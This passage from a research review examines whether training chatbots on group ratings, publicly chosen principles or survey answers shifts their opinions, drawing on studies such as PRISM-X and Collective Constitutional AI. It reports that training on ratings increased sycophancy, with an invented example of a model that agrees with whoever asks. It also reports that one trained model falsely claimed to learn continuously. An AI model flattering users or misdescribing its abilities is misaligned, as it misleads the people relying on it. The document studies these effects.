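A specific reply gives concrete advice suited to the user, a relationship-seeking one addresses the user as a friend would, and an opinionated one takes a clear position. Multiplying the two columns suggests that specificity, the most harmless change, added the most to the trained models' ratings, at about 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These figures are associations and don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings.

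The changes are modest on a ten-point scale, and they depend on one language model's judgement. They still matter because raters favoured sycophancy and training on their ratings increased it. If a developer kept collecting ratings and training on them, sycophancy could keep growing. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short test may harm them over months of use. This experiment did not measure those long-term effects.

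### Liking a model without agreeing with it

A group can prefer a model that doesn't share its opinions. Suppose 70 per cent of a town's residents support a new tax and 30 per cent oppose it. Each resident gives 80 points to a reply that agrees with them, 60 to a neutral reply and 30 to one that disagrees. The table shows the average rating for four invented models when residents mention their position.

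| Invented model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Always supports the tax | 65 |
| Always opposes the tax | 45 |
| Stays neutral | 60 |
| Agrees with whoever is asking | 80 |

The residents most prefer the model that agrees with each user. Supporters and opponents of the tax can both be happy with it, although it gives them opposite answers. When a user asks about the tax without revealing a position, the model has learned nothing that would make it support the tax.

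If the sycophantic model were not among the choices, the model that shares the majority's opinion would get the highest rating. Ratings can therefore pass a group's opinion on to a model, but only if the majority is large enough. With these scores, supporters would have to make up more than 60 per cent of the town. Below that, the neutral model would get the highest rating, even if most residents supported the tax.

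In PRISM-X, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic and slightly less likely to take a clear position. But the researchers did not compare the models' opinions with the participants', so the models could still have moved closer to the participants on some subjects. To find out, the researchers would have to give both the same survey questions.

PRISM-X gives reasons not to replace human participants with a language model, even though doing so would be cheaper. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's profile and four conversations. GPT-4o picked the same favourite as the person 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time. Across all participants, GPT-4o's ranking of the models almost matched the human ranking, but it swapped the top two.

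GPT-4o did worse when it held the conversations itself. It named the person's favourite 32 per cent of the time, and it ranked the first model in its list best in 45 per cent of cases and the last model best in 7 per cent. Its conversations also missed some of the subjects on which groups disagree most, such as abortion and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, which real participants brought up. The simulated participants tended to discuss topics like remote work and universal basic income instead.

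### What ordinary feedback training does

Most chatbots learn from feedback that isn't sorted by group. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues found a shift toward American opinion in such models, as described in the second section. Llama 2 Chat is the most relevant of them because it was the only one that learned from human ratings. The table shows how much closer it was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries, in percentage points of similarity.

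| Compared with | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The gap could have grown because the model moved toward Americans, away from the others, or both. It is also unclear whether the ratings contributed. Meta had not released the version of the model from between SFT and training on ratings, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two stages. They also had no matched model trained on ratings from Jordan or Nigeria. The movement may have come from the example answers used in SFT, which Bhatia and colleagues later found to have a large effect on models' stances.

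Another approach is to examine the reward model that carries people's ratings into a chatbot's training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. Elle had each reward model score every answer option, and turned the scores into an opinion distribution. If r is an option's score, its share is

e^r / (the sum of e^r over all the options).

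Two reward models can rank the options in the same order but have different opinion distributions, because one spreads its scores more widely. If one model scores three options 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 58, 21 and 21 per cent. If another scores them 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the shares are 45, 27 and 27 per cent.

This may partly explain why similarity to people's answers depended mainly on which reward model Elle tested. In a similar test with PRISM, the scores for participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of the groups was more stable. When Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by similarity to each reward model, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were relatively close to people with incomes under $30,000, and further from some religious groups and people with more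 extreme political views.

This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models, which were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The reward models may have picked up different opinions from their training data, or they may just give every option a similar score. Similar scores would produce a nearly even distribution of answers, which most resembles the groups whose opinions are most divided. We can't tell from the models' similarity to each group which explanation is correct.

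Elle also tried adding a description of a group to the question, as a persona prompt does. Most reward models matched the group better without the description. So a developer who has only a general reward model can't count on naming the town to make the model score replies as the town's residents would.

A chatbot may also not pick up the leaning of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues tested this with Starling, one of the seven reward models in Elle's experiment, and the chatbot that Starling's developers trained with it. They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit that ask for the name of a country, such as which one has the best flag. They paired each question with 181 countries as possible answers and ranked the countries by Starling's scores, reversing the order for questions about something bad.

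The Starling reward model's average ranking of countries closely matched how favourably Americans had rated them in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for a 2017 poll and 0.85 for a 2023 poll. But GPT-4 provided the feedback used to train Starling, so a reward model can resemble a public that never rated any of its training data. Similarity to a group is therefore weak evidence that the group's ratings shaped the model.

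The researchers then ranked the countries by the probability the chatbot assigned to each answer. This ranking had little in common with the reward model's and was much closer to those of other chatbots built on the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B, including one trained on different feedback. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model doesn't change a chatbot's opinions on subjects that its training prompts don't cover.

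That is a broad conclusion to draw from one reward model, and part of the mismatch could come from comparing reward scores with probabilities. But that comparison can't as easily explain why the chatbot resembles others with the same pretrained model, because the researchers measured all the chatbots' rankings in the same way. A developer who finds the town's opinions in a reward model should still test the chatbot itself.

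## Does training on principles chosen by the public move a model toward that public?

The most direct test so far found no sign that training a model on principles chosen by the public moves its opinions toward that public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained one model on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans and a matched model on principles written by Anthropic. The first model's answers to survey questions were slightly less like Americans' answers than the second model's were. But the principles were about how a chatbot should behave, while the survey questions were mostly about society and politics, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model followed the public's wishes.

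### From a thousand people to 75 principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the company didn't track it. They invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, since trials without this filter produced a lot of spam. The participants therefore probably paid more attention to AI than most Americans. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much because 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much looser condition than the filter.

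The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

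Polis sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than 1,002, probably because they include participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post that preceded the paper, says its own chart of the groups shows the data before that removal.

To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. For two groups, A and B, the score of a statement s is

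GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s),

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. With more groups, the formula multiplies in a probability for each one. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

The table shows three invented statements. The overall figures assume groups of 708 and 386.

| Invented statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
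|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 87% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 20% | 69% | 0.19 |

Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so they would keep only statement 1. Statement 2 has more supporters overall but would be dropped because the smaller group likes it less. The formula is meant to protect minorities in this way. It also means that every statement they kept had the support of at least 72 per cent of each group.

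The researchers set the cut-off so that the public list would be similar in length to Anthropic's own list of principles, because they did not know how the training would work with a list of a very different length. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's list, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did not base the cut-off on a theory of how much agreement is enough.

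They then merged statements that made the same point and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging keeps an idea from gaining weight just because several people submitted it, but Anthropic notes that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. The final list, called the Public constitution, has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own list, the Standard constitution.

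### Two models that differ only in their principles

The researchers trained both models with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for replacing some human feedback with a model's judgements. The model first criticises and revises its own replies using the principles, and learns from the revisions. Then a grader model reads pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train a reward model, whose scores guide further training.

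The two models differed only in their constitutions. They had the same pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seeds. This is nearly the matched comparison described in the first section, except that the second set of principles came from a company instead of another public. It can show whether the public's principles brought the model closer to Americans than Anthropic's principles did, but not whether they worked better than, for example, principles chosen by Brazilians. Each model was also trained only once, and using the same seed for both does not remove the noise from training, because different principles lead to different training data.

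The researchers counted about half the concepts in the two constitutions as overlapping. The Public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also describes what a reply should do ("most friendly") more often than what it should avoid.

### What changed and what didn't

Huang and colleagues compared both models with OpinionQA's respondents, grouped by ideology from very conservative to very liberal. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, as Anthropic had reported in 2023, and this lean did not measurably differ between them. But the model trained on the Public constitution scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model on similarity to every group.

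If we treat the comparison as an own-group advantage for Americans, that advantage is slightly negative. The researchers did not report the model's score before training on either constitution, so both models could have moved toward the public or away from it.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) asks questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. For example, a question might describe a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which one needed help. The model trained on the Public constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions tested, and the differences were especially large for disability and physical appearance. The constitution's principle on accessibility may explain the disability result.

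The other results were close.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmfulness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Human raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. Elo ratings turn these choices into a scale on which Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model, scores 0 by definition. The difference in helpfulness is well within the margin of error.

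The last row is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, where they then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful. This makes it unclear which model the raters considered safer, but the difference is small. A 22-point Elo gap means one model would win about 53 per cent of the comparisons.

### Did refusals lower the score?

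Huang and colleagues attribute the lower OpinionQA scores to refusals. The model trained on the Public constitution declined to answer more often, usually adding that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. A small increase in refusals would be enough to lower the scores if each refusal counted as 0. For example, if answered questions score 0.75 on average, refusing another 4 per cent of the questions lowers the average by 3 points.

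However, OpinionQA's original scoring excludes refusals, so refusing more often would not by itself lower the score. The researchers don't report how often each model refused, or how the scores would change if refusals were excluded. A similar drop for every group fits their explanation, but it would also fit a model that had become more certain of its answers, as text-davinci-003 did.

Some of Huang and colleagues' examples seem to point the other way. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the Public constitution explained why it was real, while the model trained on the Standard constitution replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. The researchers suggest that the public's emphasis on objectivity made the Public model readier to state established facts and less ready to take sides on political questions. That is plausible, but the Standard constitution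 includes a principle against implying that the model has opinions, which could also encourage refusals. The researchers also chose prompts likely to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how common this pattern is.

If they are right, the lower score could be a sign of success. Under the public's principles, replies should be unbiased "regardless of topic" and stick to facts over opinion. A model that follows these principles should decline to say whether abortion ought to be legal, which earns no credit on OpinionQA. Like the PRISM participants who asked for neutrality, the public may want a chatbot that doesn't repeat the public's opinions.

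### Principles about chatbots contain few political opinions

Even without refusals, these principles were unlikely to move the model toward the public's political opinions, because none of the 75 takes a position on guns, taxes or immigration. Instructing a grader model to pick the "most creative" or "least scary" reply gives it no information about what Americans think of gun control.

Training on principles can change a model's politics when the principles reward political arguments directly. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn a later version of Anthropic's constitution into 329 scoring criteria, including one for liberal arguments and one for conservative ones. They scored candidate replies on 89 of these criteria, added up the weighted scores, and used supervised fine-tuning to train three open models on the highest-scoring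 reply to each prompt.

When the researchers gave conservative arguments more weight and liberal arguments less, all three models' replies became more conservative, including on political topics left out of training. Changing the weights moved the models about as far as existing models differ from one another. The researchers set the weights themselves, and another language model judged whether liberals or conservatives would like each reply better, so the experiment doesn't show that the models moved toward a real group's survey answers. But Collective Constitutional AI left the political balance unchanged, and the experiment makes it unlikely that this happened because training on principles can't affect that balance.

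The prompts could also have weakened the effect of the public's principles. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts and called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. For example, a principle about helping people with disabilities can't change a model much if none of the prompts involves a disability.

### Consensus removes the disputed statements

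The researchers' selection method also made it hard for the principles to reflect only one side's opinions. Participants voted on whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers excluded both statements because the two opinion groups disagreed about them.

These were among the 21 statements that the researchers wrote to start the process. The researchers marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, on subjects such as free speech, democracy, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities. Only one of the eight, about not endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the finished constitution.

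Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a hopeful sign that public input could cross partisan lines. They measured how divided people were on each statement with

polarisation = 1 − |agree − disagree| / total votes,

which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the votes split evenly. The median was 0.25. If nobody passes, that is a split of about 87 to 13.

People can agree on a principle and still disagree about which replies follow it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. During training, the grader model judges which replies follow the principle, and its judgements may differ from the public's. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", from the Public constitution. Applying it requires a judgement about what is good, so the model takes over some of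 the public's power to set the standard.

The overlap between the constitutions probably also made the two models more alike. If half the ideas are the same, the grader will make many of the same choices. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models still differed on all nine measures of bias. The constitutions differed enough to change some behaviour, but they did not differ about politics.

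A researcher could test the effect of selecting for consensus without recruiting anyone, because Huang and colleagues published the votes. One constitution would contain the statements that group A supported much more than group B, and the other would contain those that group B supported much more than group A. If models trained on the two constitutions still gave the same political answers, principles about chatbots would seem to express little political opinion even when they are divisive. If the answers differed, the search for consensus would be partly responsible for the original result. But the voting groups may not match political ones, so the researcher would also need to know how members of each voting group answer political questions.

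### Measuring whether a model follows its principles

The natural test of training on principles is whether the model follows them. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of this. They relied on examples, some of which are persuasive. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the Public constitution declined, in line with the principle about the "least scary" response. The other model began telling one.

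Following one principle can also mean breaking another. When the researchers asked whether the models could learn new things, the model trained on the Public constitution answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously learning. This answer fits a principle that favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it conflicts with several principles about honesty. The other model correctly replied that it did not learn from its conversations. A useful measure must therefore score each principle separately and show where they conflict.

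In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on the Standard constitution made it follow those principles better. They trained a small Llama 3 model on the constitution's 58 principles, then gave 300 test prompts to this model and to a baseline model without that training. For each principle, another copy of Llama 3 picked the reply that followed it better. If the training had made no difference, the trained model's reply would be picked half the time.

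It won 63 per cent of the comparisons on being non-aggressive and 62 per cent on being careful with medical advice, but only 34 per cent on respecting human rights and 26 per cent on being friendly. Its average over all the principles was 45.5 per cent, slightly worse than chance. So a model can train on a principle and end up following it less well, at least as the judge scored it.

The trained model generally did better on specific principles about what to avoid than on broad ones about what to do. If that result holds up, it would be a problem for the Public constitution, because more than half of its principles say what to do. But the result comes from one small model, scored by a judge of the same size on prompts designed to test harmlessness. The trained model also resisted misuse much better than the baseline, so the training clearly had some effect. The judge may rate a cautious reply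 to a harmful request as unfriendly.

Researchers therefore need to check the judge against people. In *Reflect* (2026), which also scores replies by how well they follow a list of principles, 50 people evaluated replies for this purpose. For principles chosen by the public, the best judges would be members of that public, who know what they meant by "respectful".

With such judges, the own-group advantage has a close equivalent. Let f(T, P) be the share of test prompts on which judges say that the model trained on constitution T follows the principles in P. The advantage of training on the public's principles is then

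f(Public, Public) − f(Standard, Public).

The test should use principles that have no counterpart in the Standard constitution, just as opinion tests should use questions on which the groups disagree. It also needs prompts to which those principles apply. A positive result would show that the public's input changed the model's behaviour in the way the public asked, even if its OpinionQA scores stayed the same.

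### Later exercises in public input

Konya and colleagues tried to avoid vague principles by dividing the work between the public and experts. Around 600 people representative of the US public decided what a chatbot's replies should achieve or avoid in three kinds of conversation about mental health. Seven mental health experts decided which rules would best serve those objectives, so the public didn't have to predict whether, for example, giving a crisis line's number would help.

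The sets of objectives had the support of 96 to 98 per cent of the public. Even in the least supportive demographic group, support was at least 92 per cent. The researchers then used GPT-4o to score how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and combined the scores as

reward = Σ (score on rule × weight of rule) / Σ (weight of rule).

A rule's weight is the share of experts who think it helps an objective minus the share who think it hurts, averaged over the objectives. If a reply scores 1 on a rule with a weight of 0.6 and −0.5 on a rule with a weight of 0.2, its reward is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.625.

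Across 65 replies, the reward correlated at 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the replies met the objectives. This is a promising measure of adherence for a narrow subject, but the public never rated the replies, so the link to what people wanted depends on the experts' understanding of the objectives. Konya and colleagues suggest training a model with the reward but did not do so.

In a larger exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of several prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Three of the replies were written to cover a range of realistic opinions, which avoids some of the problem with PRISM's similar replies. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings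 about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of them, but it did not check the final proposals with the participants. The 80 per cent figure measures how well people agree with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how a model behaves after training on it. The ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without the Model Spec. Repeating the ranking without the document, or with a different one, would show how much of the agreement came from the text.

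Neither exercise compared a model's survey opinions or its adherence to the principles before and after training on the public's input. OpenAI does have a way to test adherence. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published six months before the survey results, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and said changes in its policies may explain some of it. It mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people only as preparation for using more public input in future. Running the same test on a model before and after training on the changes that came from the survey would measure the effect of that training on adherence.

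## Do the shifts hold when the question is asked another way?

A higher score on a survey benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model's opinions have moved. Changing only the layout of a question can shift a model's answers by more than people in different countries typically differ. Comparing two matched models removes errors that affect both in the same way, so an own-group advantage is better evidence than a rise in one model's score. But the comparison doesn't remove errors that affect the two models differently, and it doesn't correct for a survey that misrepresents the group.

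### The order of the options

Many models have a milder form of the preference for the first option that led Liu and colleagues to exclude three base models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about facts such as sex, income and health insurance. They repeated each question with the options in many different orders. A model that responds only to the content should then pick every letter equally often, so they measured

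A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/k,

where k is the number of options. On a two-option question, a model that always picks "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion weights or fewer. Post-trained models were about as biased as base models.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers over the different orders, the base models split almost evenly between the options on every question, including those that nearly all Americans answer the same way. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even split than to the US population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to people's answers, but was nearer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

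This suggests another explanation for some of the 2023 results. A model that spreads its answers evenly will most resemble whichever group is most divided. Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split among the ideological, income and religious groups in those polls. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a similar problem with countries. The models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of most scales, so a country whose people hold middling views would look well represented.

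### Wording, layout and free text

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. They used ten nearly identical wordings. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

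The direction a model leans seems more stable than its answers to individual questions. Both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the test under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar evidence from David Rozado, who found in 2024 that models leaned the same way on different political questionnaires.

Röttger and colleagues then asked the two models to write something, such as a blog post, giving their opinion of each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose from a list but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format itself pushes models toward agreeing or disagreeing, whatever the subject.

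Even the writing prompts told the models to take a clear stance, which many models otherwise avoid doing. When the researchers gave ten models the multiple-choice questions without telling them to pick an option, five gave a valid answer to at most one of the 62 statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued for both sides. Chatbot users may therefore rarely see the opinions that models give when forced to choose.

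Larger models have shown the same weakness. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the scale, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. All five models' answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of real answers across countries.

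The answer options can also affect whether a model appears to have an opinion. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. When given four options, none of them neutral, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, it chose that every time. The preferences from the four-option test might still matter if a user insisted on an answer, but reporting them as the model's settled view would be misleading. Training on a group's answers could likewise change only which side a model picks when it is forced to choose.

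In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers change more on opinion questions than on factual ones when the question is asked differently. They asked four families of models several versions of each question and measured how often a version produced the model's most common answer to that question.

| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
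|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 87% | 74% |
| Option labels, such as numbers for letters | 83% | 77% |
| Instruction paraphrased | 94% | 89% |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 94% | 93% |

Kamal and colleagues report a far larger effect for the order of the options, with consistency of 49 per cent on factual questions and 33 per cent on opinion questions. Those figures may be too low. The researchers say they translated new labels back to the original options, but don't say whether they did so after reordering the options. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose the same content would count as inconsistent. That would explain why the figure is so low even for factual questions, where the right answer doesn't depend on its position.

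A bigger problem may be that models can express different opinions in ordinary use than on a questionnaire. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured authoritarian attitudes in 17 models with 15 social science questionnaires and 1,000 realistic requests, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. All the models gave authoritarian answers to a substantial share of the questionnaire items, but expressed such views much less often when responding to the requests. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since many random answers to the questionnaires would also count as authoritarian. The requests may also have given the models fewer chances to express authoritarian views, although keeping only the riskier requests made no consistent difference.

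Einwiller and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The post-trained versions gave more authoritarian answers to the questionnaires than the base model, but expressed fewer authoritarian views in the realistic tasks. Someone using only the questionnaires would have concluded that post-training made the model more authoritarian.

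### Which errors cancel?

An own-group advantage is the difference between two models' scores on the same test, so some of these errors cancel out. If the format leads both models to agree with the same five extra statements, both gain or lose the same matches with group A, and the difference between their scores stays the same.

Other shared errors make a real difference between models look smaller. In an invented example, a model trained on group A's answers matches A on 50 of 100 disputed questions, and a model trained on group B's answers matches A on 30, an advantage of 20 points. If both models now choose the first option on 30 of those questions regardless of its content, they give the same answers to those 30. The advantage shrinks to about 14 points, assuming it had been spread evenly over the questions. A null result may therefore mean only that the models were not responding to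 the content of the options.

Errors that differ between the two models are more serious, because they can create a false advantage. Suppose every question has two options, and A's majority answer comes first on 60 per cent of the questions and B's on the other 40 per cent. One model could learn always to pick the first option and the other always to pick the second. On held-out questions with the same pattern, they would match A's answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, an advantage of 20 points without any change of opinion. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they reversed the order of their options.

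OpinionGPT, a set of small models trained on different groups' Reddit posts, shows how much two trained models can differ in this respect. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked these models 193 World Values Survey questions, once with the options in their original order and once in reverse. They converted both sets of answers to the same 0-to-1 scale.

| OpinionGPT model | Average answer, original order | Average answer, reversed order |
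|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Conservative | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The order affected the liberal and conservative models almost equally, so most of its effect would cancel in a comparison of the two. But it changed whether the German or the Middle Eastern model had the higher average. The Middle Eastern model's average was 0.02 higher than the German model's in one order and 0.07 lower in the other.

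Researchers can deal with this problem by shuffling the options in both training and testing and checking that the advantage appears under several wordings. Zhao and colleagues scored written replies instead of option letters, so a preference for certain letters can't explain the advantages they found. But a model can assign a higher probability to a reply without ever writing one like it for a user. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence of a similar gap, in which the option a model gives the highest probability often doesn't match its open-ended answer.

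Zhao and colleagues found some evidence in their sycophancy tests that training on survey answers also affects free writing, but they did not compare the opinions in the replies with those of either party.

### Matching the answers but missing the pattern

Even a test with no format problems can miss how people's opinions are related if it scores each question separately. Someone's view on gun laws often helps predict their view on a carbon tax, and a model could get the totals for both questions right while losing that connection.

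Here is an invented group of 100 people, with 100 simulated people produced by a model.

| Opinion | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports stricter gun laws and a carbon tax | 40 | 25 |
| Supports only stricter gun laws | 10 | 25 |
| Supports only a carbon tax | 10 | 25 |
| Supports neither | 40 | 25 |

Each policy has 50 supporters in both columns, so the model gets a perfect score on each question. For two yes-or-no questions, the correlation is

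(share supporting both − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting each policy. Among the real people it is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25, or 0.6. Among the simulated people it is 0. A campaign that wanted to know how many people support both policies would get 25 instead of 40.

Williams and colleagues could not measure this connection within individuals, because no simulated person answered more than one question. Instead, they looked at how average answers vary together across groups. For example, if the groups that attach most importance to family also show most respect for authority, the answers to the two questions are positively correlated.

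Their framework has four steps.

1. Calculate each group's average answer to every question, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the groups' averages.
3. Do the same with the answers of the models that stand in for the groups.
4. Compare the two sets of correlations, both for their pattern (do the same pairs of questions go together?) and for their size.

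This measure depends more on the answers to individual questions than the example with individuals does. If a model matched every group's average exactly, it would also get all the correlations right. But small errors in the averages can change the correlations a lot. Suppose three equally large groups average 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 on each of two questions, which gives a correlation of 1. A model that gets the first question right but gives the groups 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 on the second produces a correlation of −1, even though its overall average is still 0.50 on both questions and it is never wrong by more than 0.10 for any group.

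### OpinionGPT against persona prompts

OpinionGPT adds a separate set of weights for each group to Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Each set was trained on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman and r/AskConservatives. These posts differ from survey answers, ratings or principles, although people often state opinions in them.

Williams and colleagues compared ten of these models with Phi-3 Mini given persona prompts for the same ten groups: liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, men, women, people over 30 and "old people". They sampled 500 answers from each model to each of the 193 questions, half with the options in reverse order.

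On individual questions, OpinionGPT was closer than the untrained model to all ten groups' real answers, and closer than the persona prompts for eight of them. Its average distance from the real answers was 0.198, compared with 0.219 for the persona prompts. (The distance is a normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered options.)

For the correlations, the researchers left out 18 questions whose options have no order. They also calculated one reference point by shuffling the groups' real averages on each question, which destroys any connection between questions, and another by comparing two random halves of the real respondents.

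| | Match in pattern (higher is better) | Error in size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Shuffled averages | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the real data | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both methods did better than shuffled data but fell far short of the real pattern. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, the persona prompts' match rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT's fell to −0.018. Neither method was good at reproducing which opinions go together, and OpinionGPT was worse at it despite being better on individual questions.

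The researchers suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained models may diverge from one another, while the persona prompts all use one model, which keeps the groups' answers more consistent. They did not test this explanation. An evaluation of separate models like Zhao and colleagues' could check for the same problem by comparing whole sets of groups.

OpinionGPT's better score on individual questions may also be partly due to randomness in its answers. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's sampled answers vary. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 cut OpinionGPT's distance from 0.223 to 0.192, a bigger improvement than its lead over the persona prompts, even though a higher temperature adds no information about Germans or women. OpinionGPT's answers also varied more than the persona prompts' at every temperature.

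Williams and colleagues compared each model only with its own group, so their results don't show that a model matches its own group better than it matches other groups. And because all the tests used one small model trained on forum posts, the weak correlations don't show that training on survey answers would fail too.

### Does the group's average describe anyone?

A model can match a group's answers closely and still represent few of its members, because the group may be too broad. Williams and colleagues' Middle Eastern respondents came from Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey. If 80 per cent of people in one country and 20 per cent in another support a law, the average of the two is 50 per cent. A model that supported the law 50 per cent of the time would match that average but be off by 30 points in each country.

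The same label can also refer to different people in training and testing. OpinionGPT was trained on posts by conservatives on a forum aimed mainly at Americans. The survey's conservatives were people in any country who placed themselves at 8, 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale from left to right. A poor match between the model's answers and theirs could mean that the training failed, or that American and Turkish conservatives, for example, have different opinions.

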